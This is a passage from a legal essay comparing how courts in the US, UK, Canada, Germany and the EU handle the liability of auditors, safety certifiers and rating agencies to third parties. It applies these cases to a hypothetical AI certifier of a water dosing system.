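In the water case, the waterworks is in a similar position to a bank, because the certifier knew that the developer would show the certificate to its customers. If the waterworks lost $20 million in revenue because of the accident, it could probably sue under section 552, but in New York it would also need to have dealt with the certifier. The businesses that closed would fail all three tests, because none of them had relied on the certificate. These rules developed to protect people who read a report and act on it, which most victims of an industrial accident haven't done.

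### The argument over Osborne Computer

The fullest debate about these tests came from California. Osborne Computer made the first portable computer for the mass market and planned to sell shares to the public in 1983. Arthur Young, then one of the eight largest audit firms, approved accounts that showed a profit of $69,000 for 1982, and its partner personally delivered 100 copies of the audit opinion to the company. Investors put in money before the planned offering. But sales fell sharply, the offering never happened, and Osborne filed for bankruptcy in September 1983.

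The investors' expert listed more than forty faults in the audit and concluded that Osborne had really lost over $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning Osborne's board about the company's weak accounting controls, but his superiors did not. The jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found it liable for professional negligence and awarded about $4.3 million.

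In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (Lucas, 1992), California's Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue over negligent misstatements in the audit report if they satisfy section 552, and a wider group of foreseeable readers can sue for fraud.

Lucas worried most that an auditor's liability could far exceed its share of the blame. The client keeps the books, writes the accounts and decides who sees them, while the auditor gives an opinion that depends heavily on judgment. But when the client goes bankrupt, the auditor may be the only defendant left with money. Lucas also argued that lenders and investors can protect themselves by investigating the company, charging more for the risk, or insisting that the auditor accept responsibility to them. He doubted that wider liability would produce better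 audits, and thought auditors might instead raise their fees or turn away young and risky companies.

Justice Kennard argued in dissent that a company buys an audit largely so that outsiders will trust its accounts, and that auditors know this when they take the fee. She saw ordinary negligence liability as a way to make auditors careful. Investors cannot realistically repeat an audit before each purchase, and doing so would be wasteful. She also thought that requiring plaintiffs to prove breach, reasonable reliance and causation would limit liability.

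The argument that investors can protect themselves fits those in *Bily* fairly well. They included venture capital and pension funds, and Robert Bily was an Osborne director who had bought $1.5 million of shares from the founder. These investors could have asked Arthur Young for a direct assurance. The argument is much less persuasive for people with small sums at stake, who have nothing to offer an auditor in return for an assurance.

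Kennard is more convincing about what audits are for, and Lucas concedes much of her argument. He describes a clean opinion from a large firm as "an admission ticket to venture capital markets", and quotes the profession's standards on its responsibility to investors and lenders. His concerns about cost are harder to dismiss, since neither he nor Kennard could show how much more careful auditors would become or how many risky companies would lose access to them. But section 552 gives auditors a reason not to ask clients who will use the report, because asking may create a duty to those people.

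### Purpose in Britain and Canada

British judges limit auditors' liability by asking what an audit is for. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical goods, and then taken it over. Fidelity's accounts, which Touche Ross had audited, showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Touche Ross owed Caparo no duty even if this was true. For an auditor to owe a duty, the loss had to be foreseeable, the auditor and the claimant had to have a sufficiently close relationship, and imposing the duty had to be fair, just and reasonable. The judges found no such relationship because Parliament had made audits compulsory to help shareholders, acting together, supervise the company's managers, not to help anyone decide which shares to buy.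 Caparo already owned some Fidelity shares when the accounts came out, but this did not help its claim because it had lost money as a buyer.

Under *Caparo*, an auditor can still accept responsibility to a particular outsider. A Scottish ruling in 2002 suggested that an auditor might do so without meaning to, if it knew that a bank would use the accounts and did not disclaim responsibility. UK auditors now routinely state in their reports that they accept responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body.

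Canada's Supreme Court, like the UK's, also limits the client's own claim according to the purpose of the auditor's work. *Deloitte & Touche v Livent* (2017) concerned Livent, a Toronto theatre company whose managers had falsified its accounts for years. In 1997 its auditor, Deloitte, found irregularities but stayed on and helped Livent prepare a press release that reassured investors. Deloitte then approved the 1997 accounts. Livent became insolvent in 1998, and its receiver sued on the company's behalf.

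The court held, by four votes to three, that Deloitte was liable for the losses that followed the 1997 audit but not for those that followed the press release. Deloitte had helped with the press release so that Livent could raise money, and had carried out the audit so that shareholders could supervise the managers. Livent lost money because its shareholders did not learn of the fraud in time to stop it, and only the audit was meant to protect against that. Excluding the losses that followed the press release cut the award from about C$85 million to C$40 million.

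The majority also refused to treat the managers' fraud as Livent's own, because a company has its accounts audited partly to catch such managers. New York took the opposite approach in *Refco*. The choice matters under a rule like *Caparo*'s, because if shareholders cannot sue the auditor themselves, only the company's claim can make the auditor pay for a careless audit.

### What US securities law adds

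Investors in American listed companies can also sue under federal law, without having to prove that the auditor owed them a duty of care. Most use section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits deception in buying and selling securities. Thousands of buyers can combine their claims in a single class action, and courts usually presume that they relied on a false statement if it affected the market price. But investors have to prove scienter, which means that the auditor intended to deceive or was at least reckless.

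The Supreme Court imposed that requirement in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to invest in accounts that did not exist. To keep the scheme hidden, he forbade anyone else to open mail addressed to him. The customers argued that a competent auditor would have discovered this rule and investigated. The court held that section 10(b) covers deliberate deception but not negligence. It did not decide whether recklessness was enough, but lower courts have since held that it is, usually requiring an extreme departure from ordinary care.

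Later rulings limited whom investors could sue. *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994) ended private claims for aiding and abetting a securities fraud, meaning knowingly helping someone else commit it. In *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), two suppliers took part in sham deals that let a cable company inflate its revenue. The court held that investors could not sue the suppliers because the investors had not relied on anything the suppliers told the public. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the court added that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it.

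An auditor makes its own audit opinion, so none of these cases protects an auditor that signs an opinion it knows to be false. They do help an auditor that advises on a misleading announcement or ignores problems in accounts it has not audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can still pursue those who knowingly or recklessly assist a fraud. *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) also held that someone who deliberately spreads another person's false statement can be liable as part of a fraudulent scheme.

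Congress made these suits harder to win in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Investors must now set out facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the defendant's documents, although the best evidence of what an auditor knew is often in its own files. The Act also changed how defendants share the damages. Suppose investors lose $500 million and a jury attributes 10% of the responsibility to a reckless auditor. Under the old rule, the investors could collect all $500 million from the auditor if its client was bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the auditor owes $50 million, plus up to $25 million more if the other defendants cannot pay. An auditor that knowingly broke the law still owes the full amount. Investors of modest means who lost a large part of their wealth can also collect from a reckless auditor whatever the other defendants fail to pay.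 Researchers have since studied whether the reduced liability made auditors less careful.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter. It applies when the documents a company files to register securities for public sale contain a serious error. An auditor that agreed to have its opinion included is liable as an expert for the accounts it approved. Buyers do not have to prove scienter or carelessness, and they rarely have to prove that they read the documents. The auditor can avoid liability only by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were accurate, or that something else caused the loss. Proportionate liability does not protect it, so it may have to pay the whole award. Rating agencies have largely avoided liability under this rule.

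*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) shows how demanding the defence can be. BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds to the public shortly before it failed. Its auditor, Peat Marwick, gave the final review before the sale to a man who was on his first job as a senior accountant, was not yet a certified public accountant and knew nothing about the bowling business. He spent about twenty hours on the review and accepted the managers' answers without checking them. The court held that Peat Marwick had not investigated reasonably.

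Section 11 also avoids much of the open-ended liability that Cardozo objected to. Only people who bought securities issued under the faulty documents can sue, they have at most three years from the offering to do so, and they cannot recover more than the offering price. An auditor can therefore estimate its largest possible loss before it agrees to take part. If Osborne's public offering had gone ahead on the same accounts, the buyers could have sued Arthur Young under section 11 without having to prove that it owed them a duty of care.

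### Wirecard

German investors have no equivalent of section 11, and they cannot easily sue an auditor for negligence. Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's leading share index, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies as audit clients.

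Under the law at the time, a negligent auditor was liable to its client but usually not to outsiders. Its liability to a listed client was capped at €4 million per audit, about 0.2% of the missing cash. In 2021 the German parliament raised the cap for listed clients to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. But it did not give investors a claim of their own, so they generally still have to prove that the auditor harmed them intentionally and in a way that offends good morals. German courts accept that an auditor meets this condition if it vouches for accounts blindly and is willing to let others bear the consequences. This is close to Cardozo's idea of fraud as claiming knowledge one does not have.

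Nearly 8,700 investors had sued over Wirecard and another 19,000 had registered claims, according to stol.it's *Wirecard-Skandal*. The article describes EY as their main target because Wirecard's former managers have little money left. Shareholders are also unlikely to recover much from the insolvent company, because their damages claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors, as Reiter and Kleinmann (2026) explain in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*.

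German courts suspended many of the suits while a court in Munich heard a model case, which settles questions common to many investors' claims at once. In February 2025 that court ruled that the model case could not cover EY's clean opinions for 2014 to 2018, according to *Wirecard Newsletter 74* from SdK, a German shareholders' association. Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling. The reason was procedural, because the old law on model cases does not cover claims against the auditor, as Schebitz's *Wirecard* (2026) explains. A newer version expressly includes audit opinions, but Heuking (2025), a German law firm, thought it uncertain whether Wirecard's investors could use it.

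Neither court decided whether EY had done anything wrong. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the outcome and plan to resume the suspended suits. Some of them had argued in 2025 that they would get a judgment against EY sooner outside the model case. In February 2026, a bank that had lent to Wirecard won the right to pursue EY separately because it was suing as a lender and not as an investor, according to Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026). Heuking expected the investors to face long individual lawsuits with an uncertain result. A large lender can afford such a case more easily than someone who lost a few thousand euros on Wirecard shares.

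## Who is liable when a certified product injures people?

In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), fifteen years before he ruled against Ultramares, Cardozo let an injured car owner sue a manufacturer with which he had no contract. MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and fitted it without inspecting it. Cardozo held that a manufacturer has a duty of care, whatever its contracts say, if its product is likely to endanger "life and limb" when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. Almost every American state had adopted this rule by 1960, according to a survey quoted by Delaware's federal district court in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967).

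The fear of unlimited liability that kept Cardozo from holding auditors liable to third parties for negligence in *Ultramares* has less force when the harm is physical, because a defective wheel can hurt only people in or near the car. Motorists also can't spread the risk of a broken neck the way investors can diversify their holdings. And an injury benefits no one, whereas money lost on overpriced shares has usually gone to the seller, so the buyer's loss is partly someone else's gain.

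Most of the harm in the water case is illness, so the residents do not face the rules that would defeat the closed businesses' claims. But the certifier neither made nor sold the dosing system, so the residents would need a court to impose on it a duty like the one Cardozo imposed on manufacturers.

### The laboratory and the magazine

Allen Hempstead worked at an apartment complex in Arlington, Virginia. In January 1963 he was helping put out a fire there when a colleague's extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label carried the name of Underwriters Laboratories, the word "Inspected" and a test pressure of 500 pounds. Hempstead sued both the manufacturer and Underwriters Laboratories, which by then listed more than 375,000 products as meeting its standards.

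Underwriters Laboratories argued that it could not be liable even if it had been careless, because it had no contract with Hempstead, his employer or his colleague. A Virginia statute of 1962 had abolished that defence for manufacturers and sellers, but did not mention testing companies. The laboratory also said that it did not approve designs, but only checked whether products met its standards. The judge called this "straining at words", because listing a product amounted to approving its design. The listing had also helped to sell the extinguisher, because the county's fire code required extinguishers in apartment buildings and let the official in charge accept any type that a recognised laboratory had listed.

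The judge could find no earlier decision on whether a testing company owes a duty to people injured by its client's products. He turned to section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US case law that also contains section 552 on careless information. Section 324A covers anyone who undertakes a service for one party, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third party or their property. Anyone who does such work carelessly can be liable to the third party for physical harm, and one sufficient condition is that the carelessness "increases the risk of such harm". The developer in the water case hired the certifier to find out whether the system was safe, and a careful answer would have protected the residents. Section 324A would not help the closed businesses, because they suffered no physical harm.

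Whether a careless safety check increased the risk depends on what the court compares that risk with. The judge in *Hempstead* compared it with the risk if the laboratory had been careful. On that reading, almost any careless check increases the risk, because a careful one would have caught the fault. A court could instead ask whether the victim was worse off than if nobody had checked. On this narrower reading, an inspector who overlooks a locked fire exit does not increase the risk to workers if the factory would have stayed open anyway. The water certifier could still be liable, because the waterworks would have kept its human operators without the certificate.

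The ruling in *Hempstead* only allowed the case to go to trial. For that ruling, the judge assumed that the laboratory had carelessly approved the design. The laboratory denied this and blamed the explosion on the manufacturer, which it said had departed from the design by brazing the steel body badly to its bronze collar and cap. An AI certifier could raise a similar defence if the developer had changed the system after the tests.

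In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal extended the duty of care to a magazine publisher that had endorsed a product. A woman bought shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was seriously hurt. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, charged for advertising the shoes and for the use of the seal, and told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". The woman alleged that Hearst had either never examined the shoes or had examined them carelessly.

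The court held that, if she was right, Hearst had breached a duty to take ordinary care when it issued its seal. Hearst had in effect lent its reputation to the shoes, and some buyers would trust an apparently disinterested examiner more than the shop or the manufacturer. Hearst promised with the seal to refund or replace defective products, but the court refused to treat this promise as a limit on its liability for injuries. The court also rejected Hearst's argument that calling the products "good ones" was only an opinion.

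The judges drew on section 311 of the *Restatement*, which fits the water case even better than section 324A. Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm if the recipient reasonably acts on it. The victim can be the recipient or anyone else whom the recipient's action foreseeably endangers. The residents could argue that the waterworks relied on the certificate when it dropped human approval, and that the certifier should have expected people to drink the water. They would not have to show that they knew of the certificate themselves.

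The court rejected strict liability for Hearst. Hearst had at most examined samples, and the court thought it wrong to make an endorser pay for one bad pair of an otherwise sound shoe. That reason is weaker for software, where every customer can receive an exact copy of what the certifier tested. But the court also wanted to reserve strict liability for businesses directly involved in making or supplying products. *Hanberry* also did not make magazines liable for everything they advertise. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a claim against a publisher over a product advertised in its magazine. It described *Hanberry* as the only reported California decision to have allowed such a claim.

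Food safety auditors have since faced similar claims on a much larger scale. Verbruggen describes an outbreak of listeria in American cantaloupes that caused 147 reported cases of serious illness and 33 deaths. The melons came from Jensen Farms in Colorado, which needed a food safety certificate to sell to its distributors and retailers. The auditing company PrimusLabs provided one after a subcontractor audited the farm. Victims claimed more than $50 million from PrimusLabs and others, and several state courts accepted that the auditor owed them a duty of care. PrimusLabs settled before trial, so no court decided whether the audit had been careless. American judges have said more about whether a certifier owes a duty to injured people than about how bad its work must be to breach that duty.

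### A sunken ship and a crashed aircraft

Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet safety standards. A shipowner can hardly do business without their approval, because an unclassified ship would be too expensive to insure and no prudent charterer would hire it.

In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, which was carrying lead and zinc concentrate from South America, developed a crack in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. The US Coast Guard persuaded the owners to call in their classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK). NKK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have meant unloading the cargo, and the owners objected to the expense. On 2 March the surveyor changed his mind and allowed the ship to continue after temporary repairs. The new welding cracked the next day, and on 9 March the ship sank with more than $6 million of cargo, though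 the crew survived.

The cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowners, because the law limits a shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage. They sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss, but held by four votes to one that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

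Lord Steyn, for the majority, thought that the claim would disrupt the way shipowners and cargo owners already divided the risk of loss. International rules limit what shipowners owe for lost cargo, cargo owners can insure the rest, and premiums reflect this division. If cargo owners could recover the rest from classification societies, the societies would buy more insurance or demand indemnities from shipowners, who would then bear losses beyond the limit. Steyn also worried that NKK, a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea, would become defensive, and that societies might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and he saw no reason why a duty of care in this survey would not extend to the others.

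Lord Lloyd, dissenting, pointed out that the court had no evidence about what the extra insurance would cost or who would pay for it, and that competition might stop the societies from passing the cost on. He also thought the shipping rules were irrelevant, because they governed dealings between cargo owners and carriers, and the same cargo could have travelled under a contract they did not cover.

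Lloyd was right that the majority was guessing about premiums. Steyn was more convincing when he said that cargo owners could easily insure against the shortfall, since traders know the value of their goods and the limits on a shipowner's liability before the ship leaves port. He was less persuasive about safety, because he acknowledged the cargo owners' argument that a duty of care would make ships safer but did not explain why the threat of liability would make surveyors defensive rather than careful.

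Shipowners had apparently never won a claim against a classification society over its survey of a damaged ship either. Steyn suggested that keeping a ship seaworthy is primarily the owner's job, and that it may be hard to prove the survey caused the loss. He cited *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. American Bureau of Shipping*, a 1993 US federal appeals court ruling.

In 1998 the English Court of Appeal refused to extend this protection to aircraft inspectors. The aircraft in *Perrett v. Collins* was built from a kit, and its gearbox did not match its propeller. An inspector for the Popular Flying Association knew about the gearbox but certified the aircraft as fit to fly. On a test flight the owner could not control the descent, and his passenger was injured. The inspector and the association argued that they owed the passenger no duty and warned, much as NKK had, about insurance and the future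 of safety inspections. As Verbruggen explains, the court rejected these arguments because the aircraft could not have taken off without the certificate, and because a passenger is entitled to assume that whoever inspected it was careful.

The need for a certificate does not really distinguish the two cases. NKK's surveyor could not forbid the *Nicholas H* to sail, but the trial judge thought the ship would very probably have stayed in port without the surveyor's approval, because sailing would have had dire effects on the owner's insurance. Steyn also accepted that, in practice, a classification society controls whether a damaged ship completes its voyage.

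The kind of harm better explains the different results. *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a note on *Perrett* in a maritime law journal, describes it as the crucial consideration for the court and says that "it is more important to protect health than wealth". The rule against recovering pure economic loss does not explain why NKK escaped liability, because the cargo had been physically lost. If a sailor had drowned on the *Nicholas H*, his family could have relied on *Perrett* and might have had a claim over the same careless survey, even though the cargo owners had none.

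The Popular Flying Association was a private company, but it exercised statutory powers on behalf of the Civil Aviation Authority. British courts had often protected public bodies from negligence claims. A claimant challenging the use of a statutory power first had to show that the authority had exceeded the discretion Parliament had given it. This requirement kept judges from remaking decisions that Parliament had left to the authority. In the Scottish case *Forbes v. Dundee* (1997), a woman fell down a stairway leading to a supermarket and alleged that the local council had inspected it carelessly. The judge held that the council owed her no duty. The journal note objects that negligence law then neither compensates the victim nor deters careless inspections.

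Steyn had used a related argument to protect NKK, that governments would have to do the work of classification societies if the societies did not exist. Judging by *Perrett*, this argument seems weaker when someone has been hurt, at least if the inspector works for a private body. If a government agency had approved the dosing system, the residents might have found it much harder to sue.

### What the certifier agreed to check

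Many safety auditors have less control over a danger than the aircraft inspector had. Verbruggen argues that food and factory auditors usually have only secondary responsibility, because the client's business creates the danger and the law requires the client to deal with it. The auditor may still owe the victim a duty if it took on responsibility for the victim's safety and the victim could reasonably rely on it.

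The British Boxing Board of Control took on such a responsibility through its safety rules. Michael Watson suffered a brain haemorrhage during a fight in 1991, and the medical care required by the board's rules was behind standard practice. The court held that the board owed Watson a duty of care because it controlled the medical arrangements, had access to medical expertise and said boxers' safety was its top priority. It rejected the board's argument that it only regulated the sport and did not organise fights or arrange medical help. Watson claimed about £1 million. According to Insurance Times, the board had no insurance for such risks and went into receivership after the original ruling.

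A similar question arose after a driver died at the Goodwood racing circuit in 1998 and his widow blamed a tyre barrier that the national motor sports association had approved. In *Wattleworth v. Goodwood Road Racing Company*, the judge held that the association owed drivers a duty of care because it was an acknowledged expert and had some control over safety at the track. He also held that the circuit's owner had met its own duty by following expert advice. He observed that if the association had owed no duty, nobody would have been liable even for a carelessly chosen barrier. The waterworks could likewise argue that it had reasonably trusted a specialist certifier, and if that argument succeeded, the residents would have more need of a claim against the certifier.

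Giving expert information does not always create a duty of care. The Natural Environment Research Council, a British research body, studied water in part of Bangladesh on its own initiative and did not test it for arsenic. The Bangladeshi government relied on the council's report when providing drinking water, and a man exposed to arsenic sued the council. In *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the UK's highest court held that the council owed him no duty. The council had no control over the water supply, nobody had engaged it to make the water safe, and the claimants might have included the whole population of Bangladesh.

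The certifier in the water case is much closer to the danger, because the developer paid it to decide whether the system could run safely with less human oversight. But if the developer had sold the system to hundreds of waterworks, the certifier could make the same objection about how many people it might have to compensate. The judge in the Goodwood case was not persuaded by a similar argument about the number of drivers.

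A certifier can also reduce its liability by agreeing to check less. The Canadian retailer Loblaws had commissioned Bureau Veritas to audit a clothing supplier in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in April 2013. In *Das v. Weston*, injured workers and bereaved families sued both companies in Ontario. They lost mainly because they had sued too late under Bangladeshi law, but the courts also held that Bureau Veritas owed them no duty. It had agreed to check workplace health and safety against Loblaws's standards, which did not cover the building's structural soundness. Bureau Veritas accepted that it would have owed the workers a duty over anything it had agreed to check.

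This is fair to an auditor that never claimed to have examined the walls, but it gives certifiers a reason to exclude the most dangerous failures from their work. If the contract in the water case had covered only normal operation, the certifier could argue that it wasn't responsible for sensor faults, even if the waterworks had understood the certificate to cover them. Its defence would be weaker if the certificate declared the system safe without mentioning the exclusion, since liability under section 311 and *Hanberry* depends on what the certifier told people as well as what it had agreed to do.

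An auditor's liability may also depend on when it last inspected. Bureau Veritas had last inspected the supplier in 2012, and its contract had ended several months before the collapse. Verbruggen thinks an auditor that missed a lasting defect, such as a lack of emergency exits, may still owe a duty after its contract ends, but probably not if the danger has changed since the inspection. An AI certifier's duty might therefore end quickly if the developer updates the system every few weeks.

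Even an auditor that owes a duty may not bear the cost. Audit contracts typically require the client to reimburse the auditor if someone injured by the client's breach of safety rules sues the auditor, but this protects the auditor only while the client can pay.

### The breast implant case

PIP, a manufacturer of breast implants, made them from industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had been responsible for assessing PIP as a notified body, an organisation designated under EU law to check whether products meet legal requirements. PIP became insolvent, so a patient who had received its implants sued TÜV Rheinland instead, alleging that the company had not supervised PIP properly.

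The case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law made notified bodies liable to patients. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues summarise the EU court's 2017 *Schmitt* ruling in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*. The EU directive on medical devices gave notified bodies specific duties to supervise manufacturers, partly to protect patients, but it did not give patients a right to compensation if a notified body neglected those duties. Member states could allow such claims under their own laws, but EU law did not require them to.

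Many legal scholars criticised the ruling as inconsistent with the court's earlier decisions, and Winau and colleagues find the criticism convincing. A duty meant to protect patients does little for them if they cannot recover compensation when a notified body breaches it. The ruling also left national courts free to reach different results about the same implants.

When the case returned to Germany, the patient relied partly on TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP. German law sometimes lets an outsider claim damages for the breach of a contract that also serves to protect her. The work must affect her much as it affects the client, the client must have a legitimate interest in protecting her, and the firm doing the work must be able to identify the group of people it might have to compensate. She must also have no equivalent claim against someone else.

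The Federal Court of Justice held that the patient did not meet these conditions. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to meet the legal requirements for selling its implants, and the court would not infer from this that PIP wanted the contract to protect patients. The court also doubted that the assessment affected patients and the manufacturer in a comparable way, because a careless assessment endangered patients' health but exposed the manufacturer only to financial loss. The danger to health thus counted against the patient, although it had been the reason for recognising a duty in *Perrett*.

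The residents in the water case could lose for the same reason if they relied on the certifier's contract, because a court could conclude that the developer was buying a sales advantage rather than protection for the public. They could try a tort claim instead, which does not depend on what the developer wanted from the contract. German law allows tort claims for the breach of a rule that exists to protect people like the claimant. This helps patients, because the EU court found that a notified body's duties exist partly to protect them.

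In a tort claim, courts generally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred. A notified body cannot avoid this by choosing a more favourable law in its contract with the manufacturer, because injured patients are not parties to that contract. One approval can allow a product to be sold throughout the EU, but two patients with the same faulty implant may have different rights against the notified body if they were harmed in different countries.

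## Can a certifier defend its verdict as protected opinion?

In the United States, a certifier that breached a duty of care to its victims may still have a defence under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Credit rating agencies have long argued that the amendment protects bond ratings much as it protects newspaper editorials. Courts have often accepted this argument for ratings published to the public, but several have rejected it for ratings prepared for a limited group of large investors.

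### Why a rating might count as free speech

The agencies call a rating a prediction about whether bondholders will be paid. They argue that a prediction is an opinion rather than a statement of fact, because nobody can show it to be true or false when it is made. They also publish their ratings, and the public has an interest in knowing whether a city or a large company can repay its debts.

If a court accepts all of this, the agencies can rely on two Supreme Court rulings about newspapers. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) protects publishers unless the claimant proves actual malice, which means publishing a false statement knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) protects opinions on matters of public concern unless they state or imply something that a claimant can prove false. An investor who can show only that a rating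 was careless would lose under either ruling.

The best argument for this protection is that rating agencies might publish less if they had to pay for honest mistakes. The legal writer Gregory Husisian made this argument in 1990, and thought that competition rather than courts should keep agencies careful. But Standard & Poor's (S&P) raised its ratings once bond issuers began paying for them, which suggests that competition for issuers' business can make agencies more generous. Agencies that charge issuers also differ from newspapers, which don't usually charge the people they write editorials about. And where rules restrict institutions to highly rated bonds, a good rating is also what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence.

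### A rating that nobody ordered

The free-speech defence succeeded in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (Henry, 1999). In October 1993 a Colorado school district sold bonds to refinance its debt, and hired two other agencies instead of Moody's, which it had used before. The bonds sold well for less than two hours. Moody's then published an article calling the outlook for the district's debt "negative" because of "ongoing financial pressures", and Dow Jones repeated the remark within minutes. Orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which cost it $769,000. The district accused Moody's of punishing it for going elsewhere and of relying on financial information that was more than a year old.

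A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The judges thought "negative outlook" was too vague for anyone to prove false, because two analysts could agree on every fact about the district and still disagree about its creditworthiness. Moody's had named two specific causes of the financial pressure, a new limit on taxes and past underfunding by the state, but the district did not dispute either. The alleged revenge made no difference, because the First Amendment protects an opinion even when the speaker acts out of ill will.

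Education Week (1996) reported that after Moody's won in the lower court, its president said the company's livelihood depended on First Amendment protection. The appeals court gave the company less protection than he might have wanted. It compared Moody's to a lawyer who sells opinions on who owns a piece of land, and warned that an agency could not escape liability for materially false statements just by calling them opinions.

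That warning matters more for certifiers than for rating agencies, because certificates tend to be more specific. If the certifier in the water case declared that the dosing system had passed a named set of tests, a court could check whether it had. If the certifier only said that the system was "safe", it could more easily defend the statement as a judgement.

### Ratings for a select group of investors

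The 2008 financial crisis led to lawsuits over a different kind of rating. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were companies that sold short-term notes and used the money to buy longer-term assets, including bonds backed by mortgages. They profited from the difference in interest, but had to keep selling new notes to repay the old ones. They could legally sell these notes only to large institutions and other qualified investors. Only 28 SIVs ever existed, and none survived.

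Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle, launched in August 2005 with top ratings from Moody's and S&P, and collapsed two years later. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors sued both agencies, along with Morgan Stanley, which had arranged the deal. In September 2009 Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss their fraud claims. She accepted that the First Amendment ordinarily protects ratings, but held that an agency loses this protection when it gives them to "a select group of investors rather than to the public at large", as The D&O Diary's *Rating Agencies First Amendment Defense Rejected in Subprime Suit* (2009) reports. Moody's shares fell 7% and those of S&P's owner 10%, according to ABC News' *Ruling*.

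The Supreme Court had drawn a similar distinction in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), which concerned a false credit report sent to five subscribers who had agreed not to pass it on. The court held that the report was not a matter of public concern, so the plaintiff did not have to prove actual malice.

California's public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, had also invested about $1.3 billion in notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs. It claimed to have lost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps more than a billion. CalPERS accused the agencies only of negligence, so it could not win if the First Amendment required actual malice. The trial judge let the claim proceed in 2010. Daily Journal's *Anti-SLAPP Happy* (2011) quotes him describing the ratings as "an economic activity designed for a limited target for the purpose of making money". The agencies then asked for dismissal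 under a California law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them.

The rating agencies lost again in the California Court of Appeal in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014). The court found the argument about a limited audience persuasive, but it did not finally decide whether the First Amendment protected the ratings. Because the agencies had also posted the ratings on public websites and announced some in press releases, the court thought it was too early to say how public they were.

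The judges were more definite that a rating could count as a statement of fact. Californian law can treat a professional's opinion as one if the professional claims superior knowledge and the listener reasonably relies on it. Investors could not see what the SIVs owned, but the agencies could. Former employees testified that the agencies had set requirements for the SIVs' assets and capital, and that an SIV could not launch without a top rating. The agencies had thus helped design what they were judging, and they often received their full fee only if the notes went on sale. They also kept monitoring the SIVs, so the court saw a rating as a description of an SIV's present health as well as a forecast.

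Moody's had told subscribers not to rely on any rating when making an investment decision, but the court said this disclaimer did not address the complaint that the agencies had no reasonable basis for their ratings. The court also found enough evidence of a duty of care under *Bily*, the Osborne Computer case, because the agencies knew what kind of investor would use the ratings and for what kind of purchase.

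Courts have focused more on who received a rating than on who paid for it. In litigation over Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, a Texas court required plaintiffs to prove actual malice because the agencies had published their ratings nationally and the creditworthiness of such a large company was a public concern. In a 1996 New York case, the court refused to require this where the agency had prepared the rating under a private contract for use in a private sale. A private commission seems to weaken the defence mainly because the resulting rating usually goes to only a few people.

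Awkwardly, this approach gives an agency the most protection when the most people rely on its rating, while the investors who can sue are large institutions better able to look after themselves. The approach makes some sense as a way to avoid the unlimited liability that worried Cardozo in *Ultramares*, but it has little to do with whether the agency was taking part in public debate or selling a service. In the water case, the certifier would have a weak free-speech defence if only the developer and its customers received the certificate. It could try to strengthen that defence by posting the certificate online, and AI evaluators could try the same by publishing their reports.

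### What the analysts believed

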